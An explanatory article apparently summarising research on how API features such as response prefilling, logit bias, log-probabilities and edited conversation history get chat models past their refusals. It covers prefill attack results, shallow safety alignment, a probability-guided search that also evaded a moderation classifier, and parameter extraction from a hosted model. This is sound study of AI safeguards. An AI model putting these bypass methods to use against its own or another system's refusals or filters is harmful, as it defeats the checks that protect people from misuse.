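# API and product features that bypass a model's refusals

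## How a model's refusal depends on the request it is sent

Chat models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are language models trained to hold a conversation and to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon. *Refusal* means this trained behaviour of declining. Software developers use the models through an application programming interface (API). Depending on the provider, they may be able to write the first words of the model's reply, raise or lower the probability of particular words, hold the reply to a fixed format, or send in a made-up conversation. These features have everyday uses, but they can also produce an answer from a model that would have refused the same request without them. Researchers have been measuring how often this happens since 2023.

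### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it produces them singly. At each step it takes in the whole text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low.

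Take a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and the text "The cat sat on the". Let "mat" have a logit of 4, "sofa" 3 and "roof" 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities come to about 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. The software draws one token in those proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it happens to draw "sofa", every later step starts from a text that has a sofa in it. The probability of a whole reply y₁…yₙ to a request x is therefore a product of steps, each of which depends on everything before it:

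P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Two properties of the formula matter for refusals. First, only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since the ratio of two probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T). At T = 1, "mat" is about 2.7 times as likely as "sofa" because its logit is higher by one. Second, softmax never gives a token with a finite logit a probability of exactly zero.

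### From a conversation to a single text

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model, like other models of its type, continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns a conversation into that sequence. It writes each message between special marker tokens, which show where a turn begins and whether it belongs to the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant (the model). For the question "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?", the template writes a marker that opens the user's turn, then the question, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

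The role markers are conventions, and they differ even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models built on the same base model. *Templates for Chat Models*, an older Hugging Face guide, states that language models have no intrinsic special handling for roles. If a model behaves differently in the assistant's turn, it learnt to do so from training texts that contained the markers.

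A marker therefore shows whose turn a passage is in, but not who wrote it. If the model answers "The sun." and the developer then asks a second question, the model receives a sequence of tokens with "The sun." in an assistant turn. If the developer had typed those words instead, the sequence would be the same, and so would the probabilities the model computes from it. Only the style of a passage could reveal that the model didn't write it.

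Many APIs are stateless, meaning that the provider keeps no record of the conversation and the developer's program resends the whole exchange with every request. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* also describes its interface as stateless by default, and Anthropic tells developers that they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* reference page states that assistant messages "are presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions".

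Both companies can also store conversations on their servers. OpenAI can keep a conversation under a lasting identifier, while Anthropic has a beta version in which the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. The model did not necessarily write every assistant message in a stored conversation, because OpenAI lets developers start one with up to 20 items, including assistant messages.

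### What refusal training changes

Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned to continue almost any kind of text. They show it requests paired with the replies they want, or reward the replies they prefer, and adjust its parameters until those replies become likely.

Suppose a developer trains a toy model to decline requests for poems, and its replies can open only with "Sure" or "Sorry". Before training, "Sure" has a logit of 3 and "Sorry" a logit of 0, so the model agrees about 95% of the time. Training moves the logits to 0 and 4, which gives "Sorry" a probability of 98.2% and "Sure" 1.8%. The model can still write poems, and when a reply does open with "Sure", a poem is the natural continuation. Real refusals also depend heavily on the first few words of the reply, which is why prefilling works.

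OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer its safety policy permits, rather than simply to refuse unsafe requests. It calls this approach safe completions and reports that it improved both safety and helpfulness over refusal-based training. Like refusal training, it works by changing which replies the model is likely to give.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can leave some chance that it will comply. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without any trick in the wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. None succeeded in their baseline test. They then drew 100 replies to each request at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default. A second model, acting as judge, rated the reply selected from each hundred as harmful for half of the requests. That figure is rough, because some of the replies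 were incoherent or off the subject and the researchers had not checked the judge's accuracy. It also does not carry over to the models of 2026. But only the number of draws had changed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a refusal completely blocks harmful replies. Nguyen and colleagues describe "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

### The model, the interface and the classifiers

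A commercial AI service has at least three layers, which discussions of refusals often confuse. The model computes the logits. The interface is the software around the model that applies the template, accepts or rejects the developer's settings and samples the tokens. Many providers also add safety classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or replies and can block them.

A developer may see the same signal whether the model refuses a request or a classifier blocks it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) point out in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both return the stop reason "refusal" on Anthropic's API. An additional field names the classifier's category, such as cybersecurity or biology. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can block a request before any output or partway through a reply, and the developer can have the API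 pass the blocked request to another Claude model.

Google keeps its filters visibly separate from the model. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that when a filter blocks a reply, it deletes the content and gives the model no feedback. Developers can adjust some filters on the Gemini API. Google's *Safety settings* lists these as off by default, but protections against core harms such as child endangerment are always on. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. It may delay a reply while it runs further checks, and it can cut off access for a single end user or a whole organisation.

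The features that bypass refusals let a developer use the request to change what the model produces, either by adjusting the logits or by writing the opening words of the reply. A classifier can still check the finished reply.

Who controls the layers depends on how people access the model. With a hosted model, available only through the provider's service, the provider decides which features exist. Anthropic, for example, accepts a prefill on Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error on all later ones. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the person running it controls the template, the sampling and every other setting, and need not install a classifier. Hugging Face's widely used software library has an option that removes the end marker from the last assistant message so that the model continues it. The example in its guide is a half-written line of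 JSON, a common data format.

A consumer chat product and a developer API differ in a similar way, even when both use the same hosted model. In the chat product, the company writes the system message, stores the conversation and chooses the settings, while users usually supply only their own turns. With the API, the developer does most of this and also takes on some of the filtering. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a free moderation tool and adds that developers may prefer to build their own filter.

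Four kinds of feature recur in the research on bypasses.

| Feature | What it lets the user control | An ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The first words of the current reply | Starting a multiple-choice answer just before the letter |
| Logit bias, often with log-probabilities | The scores of chosen tokens; log-probabilities show the result | Steering a sorting program towards "yes" or "no" |
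| Constrained decoding and forced tool use | The form of the reply, or whether the model must call a tool | Filling in a record that another program will read |
| Edited history | Earlier turns, including the assistant's | Giving the model sample answers to imitate |

Logit bias lets a developer add a chosen number to the logits of particular tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, every token that would break the format the developer has set out in a schema, which is a formal description of that format. Forced tool use makes the model call an outside function when it might otherwise have replied in text.

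In Anthropic's example of an ordinary, harmless prefill, the user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three options, the developer begins the model's answer with "The answer is (", and the model adds only the letter C. But Anthropic's advice on what to use instead of prefills lists "fewer refusals" among the things a developer might want, along with a consistent role, so the ordinary uses and the bypass partly overlap.

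### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the strength of a bypass as an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which a test obtained a harmful answer. The definition leaves open how many times the tester may try and who decides that an answer is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues write the common version as follows, for n requests and at most K replies to each:

ASR = (number of requests with at least one reply that the judge passes) / n

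A success rate that counts a request as successful if any try succeeds will rise with the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A method that works on 1% of tries therefore reaches about 60% after 90 tries, even though the method hasn't improved.

Two sets of requests can have the same average success rate per try but different success rates over many tries. If two requests each succeed 1% of the time, each has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If one never succeeds and the other succeeds 2% of the time, the average per try is still 1%, but the average chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries drops to about 43%.

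The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open-weight models, including one that translates the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A keyword judge, which counts any reply without stock refusal phrases as a success, counted 144 successes for that method in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A judge model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was counted four, or 2.7%. The researchers read 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so the keyword judge had counted many failed attacks as successes.

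Keyword judges, which detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", are particularly unreliable for testing interface features. If a schema forces the model to reply with a list of numbers, the reply contains no apology, so the judge counts it as compliance even if it doesn't answer the request.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when two success rates can support a claim that one system is safer or one attack stronger. Each rate must be a valid measurement of the quantity it estimates, and it must make sense to compare the two quantities. Studies of attacks often compare a best-of-many rate with a single-try rate, which they liken to comparing three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one, something nobody would do. They also define a system to include its configuration, such as the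 system prompt, temperature and token sampling method, so on their view a success rate describes a model under particular settings. This is the only sensible reading for bypasses that work by changing the settings, and a low rate under a provider's defaults is weak evidence about the same model with prefilling switched on.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a model often lacks the information to tell whether a request is misuse, because the harm depends on what someone will do with the text. A phishing email, for example, may have the same wording as an ordinary email about a deadline, with the malicious part in a link or attachment that the model never receives. A model that refused to write every such email would also have to refuse ordinary business letters. Adversaries can always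 withhold the context that would reveal their purpose, so the model will accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They add that closed models may have an advantage because their providers can monitor queries and review an account's whole history, while the model sees only one request at a time.

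Their concern is misuse that needs no bypass, rather than jailbreaks, which they call potentially fixable. Interface features that bypass refusals therefore do not prove them right, but they do create a similar problem. Just as the model in the phishing case has no information about where its email will go, a model with an edited history has no information about where its own earlier turns came from.

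There is some evidence, though not from studies of misuse, that deployment conditions can matter more than the choice of model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared models on multiple-choice radiology questions and found that deployment conditions, such as the quality of the evidence supplied with a question, explained more of the variation in high-risk errors than the model family did. However, nobody was trying to cause those errors.

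The most direct reply is that the essay's title claims too much. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts many of the essay's points but argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions, such as sexual material involving children, which is harmful however it is used, and they deny that training models to refuse is useless. Given these concessions, they show that refusals are insufficient protection, but not that safety lies outside the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can be made to do, concludes that developers should combine controls on the training data, the model and the surrounding system, because each fails in its own way when used alone.

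The reply is strongest for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can no longer monitor queries, withdraw a feature or require a classifier, so any protection it still provides has to be in the model. A hosted provider can do all three, and for hosted models Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger.

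## Token probabilities and logit bias, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI and Google restricted what developers could do with log-probabilities and logit bias. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each token, and logit bias lets developers change those likelihoods. The companies acted because researchers had shown that the two settings together could expose part of a hosted model's parameters, not because refusals had failed. However, the settings can also be used to bypass refusals, and the changes affected that use too.

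### Why APIs offered them

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes logit bias as a list of tokens, each with a bias from −100 to 100. Values between −1 and 1 slightly change a token's chance of being chosen, while −100 should ban the token and 100 should make the model choose only that token. Developers can also request the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, up from five in early 2024.

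The simplest use of log-probabilities is classification. If a developer asks a model whether an email is spam, the log-probability of its one-word answer distinguishes a confident "yes" from a near tie, so the program can file the clear cases and pass the rest to a person. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The developer can also use log-probabilities to check calibration. Developers have used logit bias to keep a model to a permitted vocabulary, or to shift its style in ways that would otherwise take further training.

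Researchers used the two settings as a measuring instrument. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested whether five models could follow nested mental states, such as what one character thinks another believes. They wrote seven short stories with 20 true-or-false statements each. The first word of a model's reply would have been a crude measure, because a model may divide its answer among "True", "true" and "TRUE", which are different tokens. The researchers therefore collected the log-probability of each spelling, turned these into probabilities and computed

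P(affirmative) = (sum for the "true" spellings) / (sum for the "true" spellings + sum for the "false" spellings)

If the three spellings of "true" had probabilities of 40%, 15% and 1%, and those of "false" 20%, 8% and 1%, the result would be 56 / 85, or about 66%. The formula leaves out the remaining 15%, which belongs to words that mean neither. A result above 50% counted as "true".

Google's older models had a scoring interface that accepted candidate words directly. OpenAI's API had none, so Street and colleagues submitted the candidates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the logit bias setting. A bias can move a word into the short list of tokens whose log-probabilities the API returns, and applying the same bias to every candidate within one request does not change their relative odds. By this measure, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from adult humans overall, while LaMDA, an early Google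 model, answered "true" to every statement. The researchers had to leave out Gemini because its API did not expose log-probabilities at the time.

### A bias worked through with two tokens

With a bias bᵢ on each token, and at a temperature of 1, the softmax function becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ)

Suppose a model can open its reply with only two tokens, one that declines the request and one that answers it. The declining token has a logit of 5 and the answering token a logit of 1. This gap of 4 makes the declining token about 55 times as likely, with a probability of 98.2% against 1.8%. If the developer adds a bias of 6 to the answering token, its logit rises to 7, two above the other, and its probability rises to 88.1%. The model computes the same logits in both cases, and the software adds the bias afterwards.

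A bias of b multiplies a token's odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by exp(b). For a bias of 6 the factor is about 403. Anyone who knows the bias can divide it out again, and Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, give the formula:

p_true = p_biased / (exp(b) × (1 − p_biased) + p_biased)

In the example this is 0.881 / (403.4 × 0.119 + 0.881), which comes to 0.018, the original 1.8%.

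With only two tokens, the API would list both without this method. But GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and an API that returned only the top five hid nearly all of them. By adding a bias and then correcting for it, users could recover the probability of any chosen token. Rounding limits the method. A bias of 20 would raise the answering token's probability to 99.99999%. If the API rounded that to four decimal places, it would report exactly 1, and the formula would also return 1, regardless of the original probability.

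For refusals, the recovered figure shows how much probability the training left on an answer, and so how well repeated tries would work.

### Pushing the output and guiding a search

Logit bias weakens refusals by changing the model's output directly, whatever the prompt. Log-probabilities don't alter the reply, but a person trying to get past a refusal can use them to check whether each new prompt came closer to producing the reply they want.

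Logit bias is an imprecise way to get past a refusal. Hayase and colleagues found that OpenAI's API accepted only one set of biases for a whole reply, so a bias strong enough to secure the first word keeps promoting that word at every later position. Prefilling sets the opening words without biasing later ones. Using a bias to suppress refusal words has a different weakness, because a model has many ways to decline. Suppose the only possible first words are "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Sure", with logits of 5, 4 and 1. The model then declines about 98.7% of the time. A large negative bias on "Sorry" almost eliminates it, but "Unfortunately" takes over most of its share, and the model still declines about 95% of the time.

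Most of the evidence that altered token probabilities defeat refusals comes from open-weight models, whose users can change the scores at every step. In their survey, *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) group together methods that steer a model towards tokens it ranked low, or that suppress refusals and favour agreement early in the reply. They judge these methods highly competitive with ones that need fuller access to the model's internals, but add that the methods may weaken when an API hides its probabilities. The studies of this kind in their overview table used the open-weight models Llama, Vicuna and Mixtral. These studies therefore show that refusals give way when someone controls the scores completely, but provide much less evidence about what a hosted API's single list of biases could do.

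Log-probabilities let a searcher detect small differences between prompts. Suppose someone wants a model to name "haddock" when asked for a fish, and one wording of the question gives "haddock" a probability of 0.01% while another gives it 0.02%. A person who sees only the replies would need tens of thousands of them to tell the two wordings apart. The log-probabilities, −9.2 and −8.5, show the difference after one request each. A searcher can also add the log-probabilities of each token to score a prompt by how likely it makes an entire sentence, because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step.

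Hayase and colleagues built a search on this principle and tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version of the model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. They tried to make it produce 574 harmful sentences word for word. The program varied a prompt, used a small local model to discard unpromising variants, and scored the rest by the log-probability that OpenAI's model gave the target sentence. It succeeded for 79.6% of the sentences at a cost of up to 10 cents each, and for 86.0% at up to 20 cents. Because OpenAI's API did not always give the same output for the same input, the researchers reran their solutions, and 519 of them, about 90%, produced the target again.

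Log-probabilities explain only part of this success. For 161 of the sentences, the starting prompt was enough and no search took place. When the researchers started from random prompts instead, they succeeded on only two of the first 20 sentences. A comparison on open-weight models better isolates the effect of the probabilities. Prompts that an earlier method had tuned on one version of Vicuna never produced the exact target on a smaller version. When the smaller model's probabilities guided the search, the success rate for the same pair of models was 38.8%.

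Making a model produce a fixed sentence is also different from overcoming its refusal. It is harder in one respect, because a paraphrase counts as a failure. AutoDAN, a jailbreak method adapted to this test, produced only one of the 574 sentences. But a model can repeat a hostile sentence without agreeing to help with anything, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was not a chat model that declined requests the way its successors did. The experiment is good evidence that log-probabilities help a search, but only indirect evidence about refusals.

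The same search worked on a safety classifier. OpenAI's moderation service returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and Hayase and colleagues used the sum of the scores in place of a log-probability. The classifier left 34% of the unaltered sentences unflagged. After 2,000 requests, the researchers had found a 20-token ending that left 99.2% of sentences unflagged when added to ones not used in the search. Any score that changes slightly when the text changes slightly can guide such a search, whether it comes from the model or from a filter around it.

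### How the two settings exposed part of a model

OpenAI and Google restricted these settings in response to a finding about model theft, not harmful replies. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary API to recover the last layer of several OpenAI models. The company had kept that layer secret, along with nearly everything else about the models' design.

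Their method exploits a bottleneck at the end of a language model. Before it scores the vocabulary, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of parameters, the matrix W, to produce one logit per token:

z = W × h

The hidden state h has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Llama, for instance, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the version. The logits therefore cannot all vary independently.

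In a toy model, the hidden state might have two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary three tokens with logits a, b and a + b. Three different prompts might give the logits (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4). Someone who had never seen the model's parameters would notice that the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and would conclude that only two independent numbers determine all three. In a real model the relations are less obvious, but standard linear algebra finds them. When Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the number of independent directions grew with every new prompt until it stopped at 2,048, the length of the model's hidden state. The same calculation yields the matrix W, apart from an unknown transformation that no amount of querying can remove.

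The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned a full list of logits. But some let users set a logit bias and see log-probabilities, and a user could rebuild the list by biasing a few tokens at a time and correcting for the known bias. OpenAI gave permission for the experiment. The researchers learned the length of the hidden state for two older models, ada and babbage, for about $1 and $2, and recovered the entire last layer for about $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they learned only the length, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the full layer would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it, to keep the parameters secure. OpenAI confirmed the lengths for GPT-3.5 Turbo and asked the researchers not to publish them.

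The attack recovered only the model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last one. They thought that knowing it might improve other attacks, but left that question to later work. They did not test whether a model would answer a request it was trained to refuse.

Before publishing, the researchers informed every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not vulnerable to this attack but might be to a variant. They also deleted the data they had extracted from OpenAI's models. A second group independently found the same weakness at about the same time, which supports the researchers' view that it would not have stayed secret for long even if they had not published.

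They discussed several remedies, each with a drawback. Removing logit bias would stop their method but break legitimate programs that rely on it. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would keep some of those programs working. Adding noise to the logits would make the model less useful, and limiting the number of biased requests per prompt would require the provider to track all its users' queries. Refusing requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities would leave each setting available separately and make the attack about ten times as expensive.

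### What OpenAI changed, and what it left open

Until about September 2023, OpenAI let developers obtain log-probabilities for text they had written themselves, so they could score any sentence after any prompt in a single request. Hayase and colleagues developed their indirect method, which uses a bias and a correction, because OpenAI had removed that option.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the work on parameter theft. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI's change came in March 2024, after which a logit bias no longer affected which tokens appeared in the list of top log-probabilities. A developer could still make a token more likely and see it in the reply, but could no longer pull an unlikely token into the list to read the log-probability that the correction formula needed.

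Three methods still worked after the change. First, logit bias still altered the reply, so users could still push the model directly toward chosen tokens. Second, the API still reported the most likely tokens, so a searcher could keep tracking a target token that was already in the list. Third, a user could recover the hidden values from the replies alone. In the two-token example, the answering token becomes the most likely once its bias passes 4, so finding that threshold reveals the gap between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues had tested methods that use no log-probabilities, and the best of them needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with a quarter of a request with log-probabilities. According to Hayase and colleagues, this third method still worked on OpenAI's API in May 2024 but made their search significantly more expensive.

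For refusals, the restriction made a guided search harder but did not change the other risk. It also limited measurement. Street and colleagues had questioned GPT-3.5 in December 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024. A few months later, they could have read only candidate words that the model already ranked near the top.

### Availability at the end of 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI's reference page still lists log-probabilities and logit bias, with a warning that support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. These models write hidden reasoning before they reply, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove log-probabilities from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Two of the models in the guide have no "none" option, so they don't offer log-probabilities.

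| OpenAI model | Can reasoning be off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

The entry for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that the model does not support token probabilities or logit bias. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on November 17, mentions no change.

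Support for logit bias is less clear. The GPT-6 guide does not list it among the parameters to remove, which is weak evidence that a given model accepts it. In mid-2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed logit bias and log-probabilities as unsupported on the reasoning models of that period.

In 2026, users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, compared which log-probabilities several models returned with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned them for up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for the chosen token but gave a server error when a developer requested two or more alternatives, though a user later reported that GPT-5.4 had begun to work. These are users' own tests, and the errors look more like faults than deliberate policy. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1, the most dependable model in the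 comparison, on April 1, 2027.

OpenAI does not explain in its guides why it withholds log-probabilities when a model reasons. One possible reason is that the numbers would mean less. Suppose a model's hidden reasoning leads to "true" in seven runs out of ten and "false" in the other three, and the model then assigns 99% probability to whichever word it reached. A single request that returned "true" would report 99%, although the model answers "true" only about 70% of the time. A wish to protect hidden reasoning or make models harder to copy would explain the policy equally well, and the guides contain no evidence that favors one explanation.

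The arrangement still allows classification, the oldest use of log-probabilities, since OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends turning reasoning off for that task, among others. In October 2026 OpenAI also introduced a Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna and returns typed answers to as many as 400 questions per request. It serves some of the same purposes, though the announcements do not mention probabilities. Moderation scores have also become easier to obtain, because since June 2026 developers have been able to request them for the input and output along with the reply.

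The available evidence on Google is older. Carlini and colleagues listed the API for PaLM-2, Gemini's predecessor, as vulnerable before Google changed it, and the Gemini API exposed no log-probabilities when Street and colleagues ran their study. A search found no current documentation from Google or Anthropic on log-probabilities or logit bias, so it is unclear whether any Gemini or Claude model offers them at the end of 2026.

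## Response prefilling and why refusals fail under it, 2023 to 2026

Prefilling means that the developer writes the start of the model's reply. It does not require access to probabilities or a search for a clever prompt. In several open-weight chat models, prefilling a few words that agree to a harmful request removes nearly all refusals. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers worked out much of the reason.

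### What a prefill changes

Let x stand for the request, together with the template's markers, and suppose the developer supplies the first k tokens of the reply, ŷ₁…ŷₖ. The model then draws its own first token at position k + 1:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ)

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, define prefilling in essentially this way. A prefill removes the first k factors from the product that gives the probability of a whole reply, which leaves

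P(yₖ₊₁…yₙ | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ) = P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ) × … × P(yₙ | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ, yₖ₊₁…yₙ₋₁)

Prefilling doesn't change the model's parameters, but the probability of the full reply no longer includes the model's own chance of opening it that way. If a user asks for facts about otters and the developer starts the answer with "1.", it no longer matters whether the model would have chosen a numbered list 60% of the time or 0.1%.

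A refusal that depends on the probabilities of a response's first tokens disappears when a developer prefills those tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) illustrates this with an extreme case, in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 but would complete the answer with a probability of 1 once that token was in place. The product of the two probabilities is 0, so the model looks perfectly safe in its normal replies. A developer who supplies the first token gets the rest of the answer every time.

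### The first demonstration

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, tested prefill attacks on four open-weight chat models, two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They sent 485 harmful requests under three conditions: no prefill, an opening that only agreed to the request, and a longer opening that agreed and then broke off just as the answer began. A helper model without safety training wrote the longer openings. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, credit Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues with introducing this kind of attack.

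One of the researchers read the smaller Llama 2 model's replies and judged 0.4% harmful without a prefill, 35.3% after a prefill that only agreed to the request, and 90.9% after the longer prefill. Llama Guard, a classifier the team used for all four models, labeled only 66.2% of the replies in that last group harmful. Like keyword judges, it tended to miss harmful replies that also contained an apology. For the smaller Vicuna model, the classifier labeled about 85% of replies harmful after the prefill that only agreed, and the longer prefill barely raised that rate.

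These figures measure compliance more than usefulness. Vega and colleagues counted a reply as harmful even if the model began to refuse after giving some of the content, and they observed that some replies from successful attacks were vague or wrong.

The attack works only if the user can write the start of the assistant's turn, which is always possible with an open-weight model. The researchers left OpenAI's ChatGPT and chat API out of their study because these probably did not allow it. Some hosted models did. In 2024 Qi and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic offered prefilling on Claude as a way to steer replies. The company has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models.

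### A refusal a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and they called this shallow safety alignment. To test it, they compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had learned to continue text but had no safety training. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

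D = Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chat model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the base model's. D is zero when the two models agree completely. In the earlier toy model that declines requests for poems, training cut the probability of "Sure" from about 95% to 1.8%, which gives a divergence of 2.9. If training raised a token's probability from 10% to 12% later in the reply, where only two tokens were possible, the divergence would be only about 0.002.

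Because the chat models would rarely write harmful answers, the researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests. They then ran the chat models and their base models, which had no safety training, over these answers and compared their predictions for each next token. In both families, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later on. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones, so the training still had some effect late in the answer.

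In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' replies with a refusal instead. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the prefill "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that an apology is usually followed by more apology. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few stock openings likely. The chat version of Llama opened 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

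The researchers then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of the harmful answers, and had GPT-4 judge what the model wrote next.

| Tokens supplied | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Without a prefill, the rate of harmful responses was close to zero. The first five prefilled tokens caused most of the increase, as the shallow-alignment account predicts. But the rate then levelled off, and for more than two-fifths of the requests the chat model still did not produce a harmful continuation when 40 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled.

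A toy case shows how much can depend on the opening. Suppose a model declines at the first token with a probability of 0.95 and, if it has not yet declined, at each later token with a probability of 0.02. Without a prefill, it declines within 21 tokens about 97% of the time. If the developer supplies the first token, the model loses its best chance to decline, and the probability that it declines within the next 20 tokens is

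1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

When its response is prefilled, the model continues with the answer about two times in three, although its parameters have not changed. A late refusal is also less effective than an early one, because the reply may already contain what the user wanted.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models learn from examples and rewards. People do not naturally write replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse, so the examples contain none. A model trained by reward on its own replies hardly ever produces a harmful opening once it has learned to open with a refusal, so the training almost never penalises what would follow such an opening.

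Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training on a written refusal raises the probability p of each of its tokens by reducing the loss −ln p. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's own logit is p − 1, so less likely tokens receive larger corrections. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, the slope is −0.95. If it gives a later word 99%, because the sentence can hardly continue any other way, the slope is −0.01. The correction to the first word is therefore 95 times as strong, and training leaves the later predictions roughly unchanged.

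To test whether base models behave this way, Lyu and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high. Their formal proof assumes that these probabilities approach 1. They acknowledge that the measurements support only a weaker version of this assumption, noting that a probability of about 0.5 is already high for a particular word in open-ended text.

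If this account is right, a model should be vulnerable wherever harmful text has begun, not only at the start of its reply. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage partway through a refusal could also make the rest of the reply harmful. The phrase "a few tokens deep" describes where the training had its effect, but the underlying weakness is the model's tendency to continue whatever text has begun.

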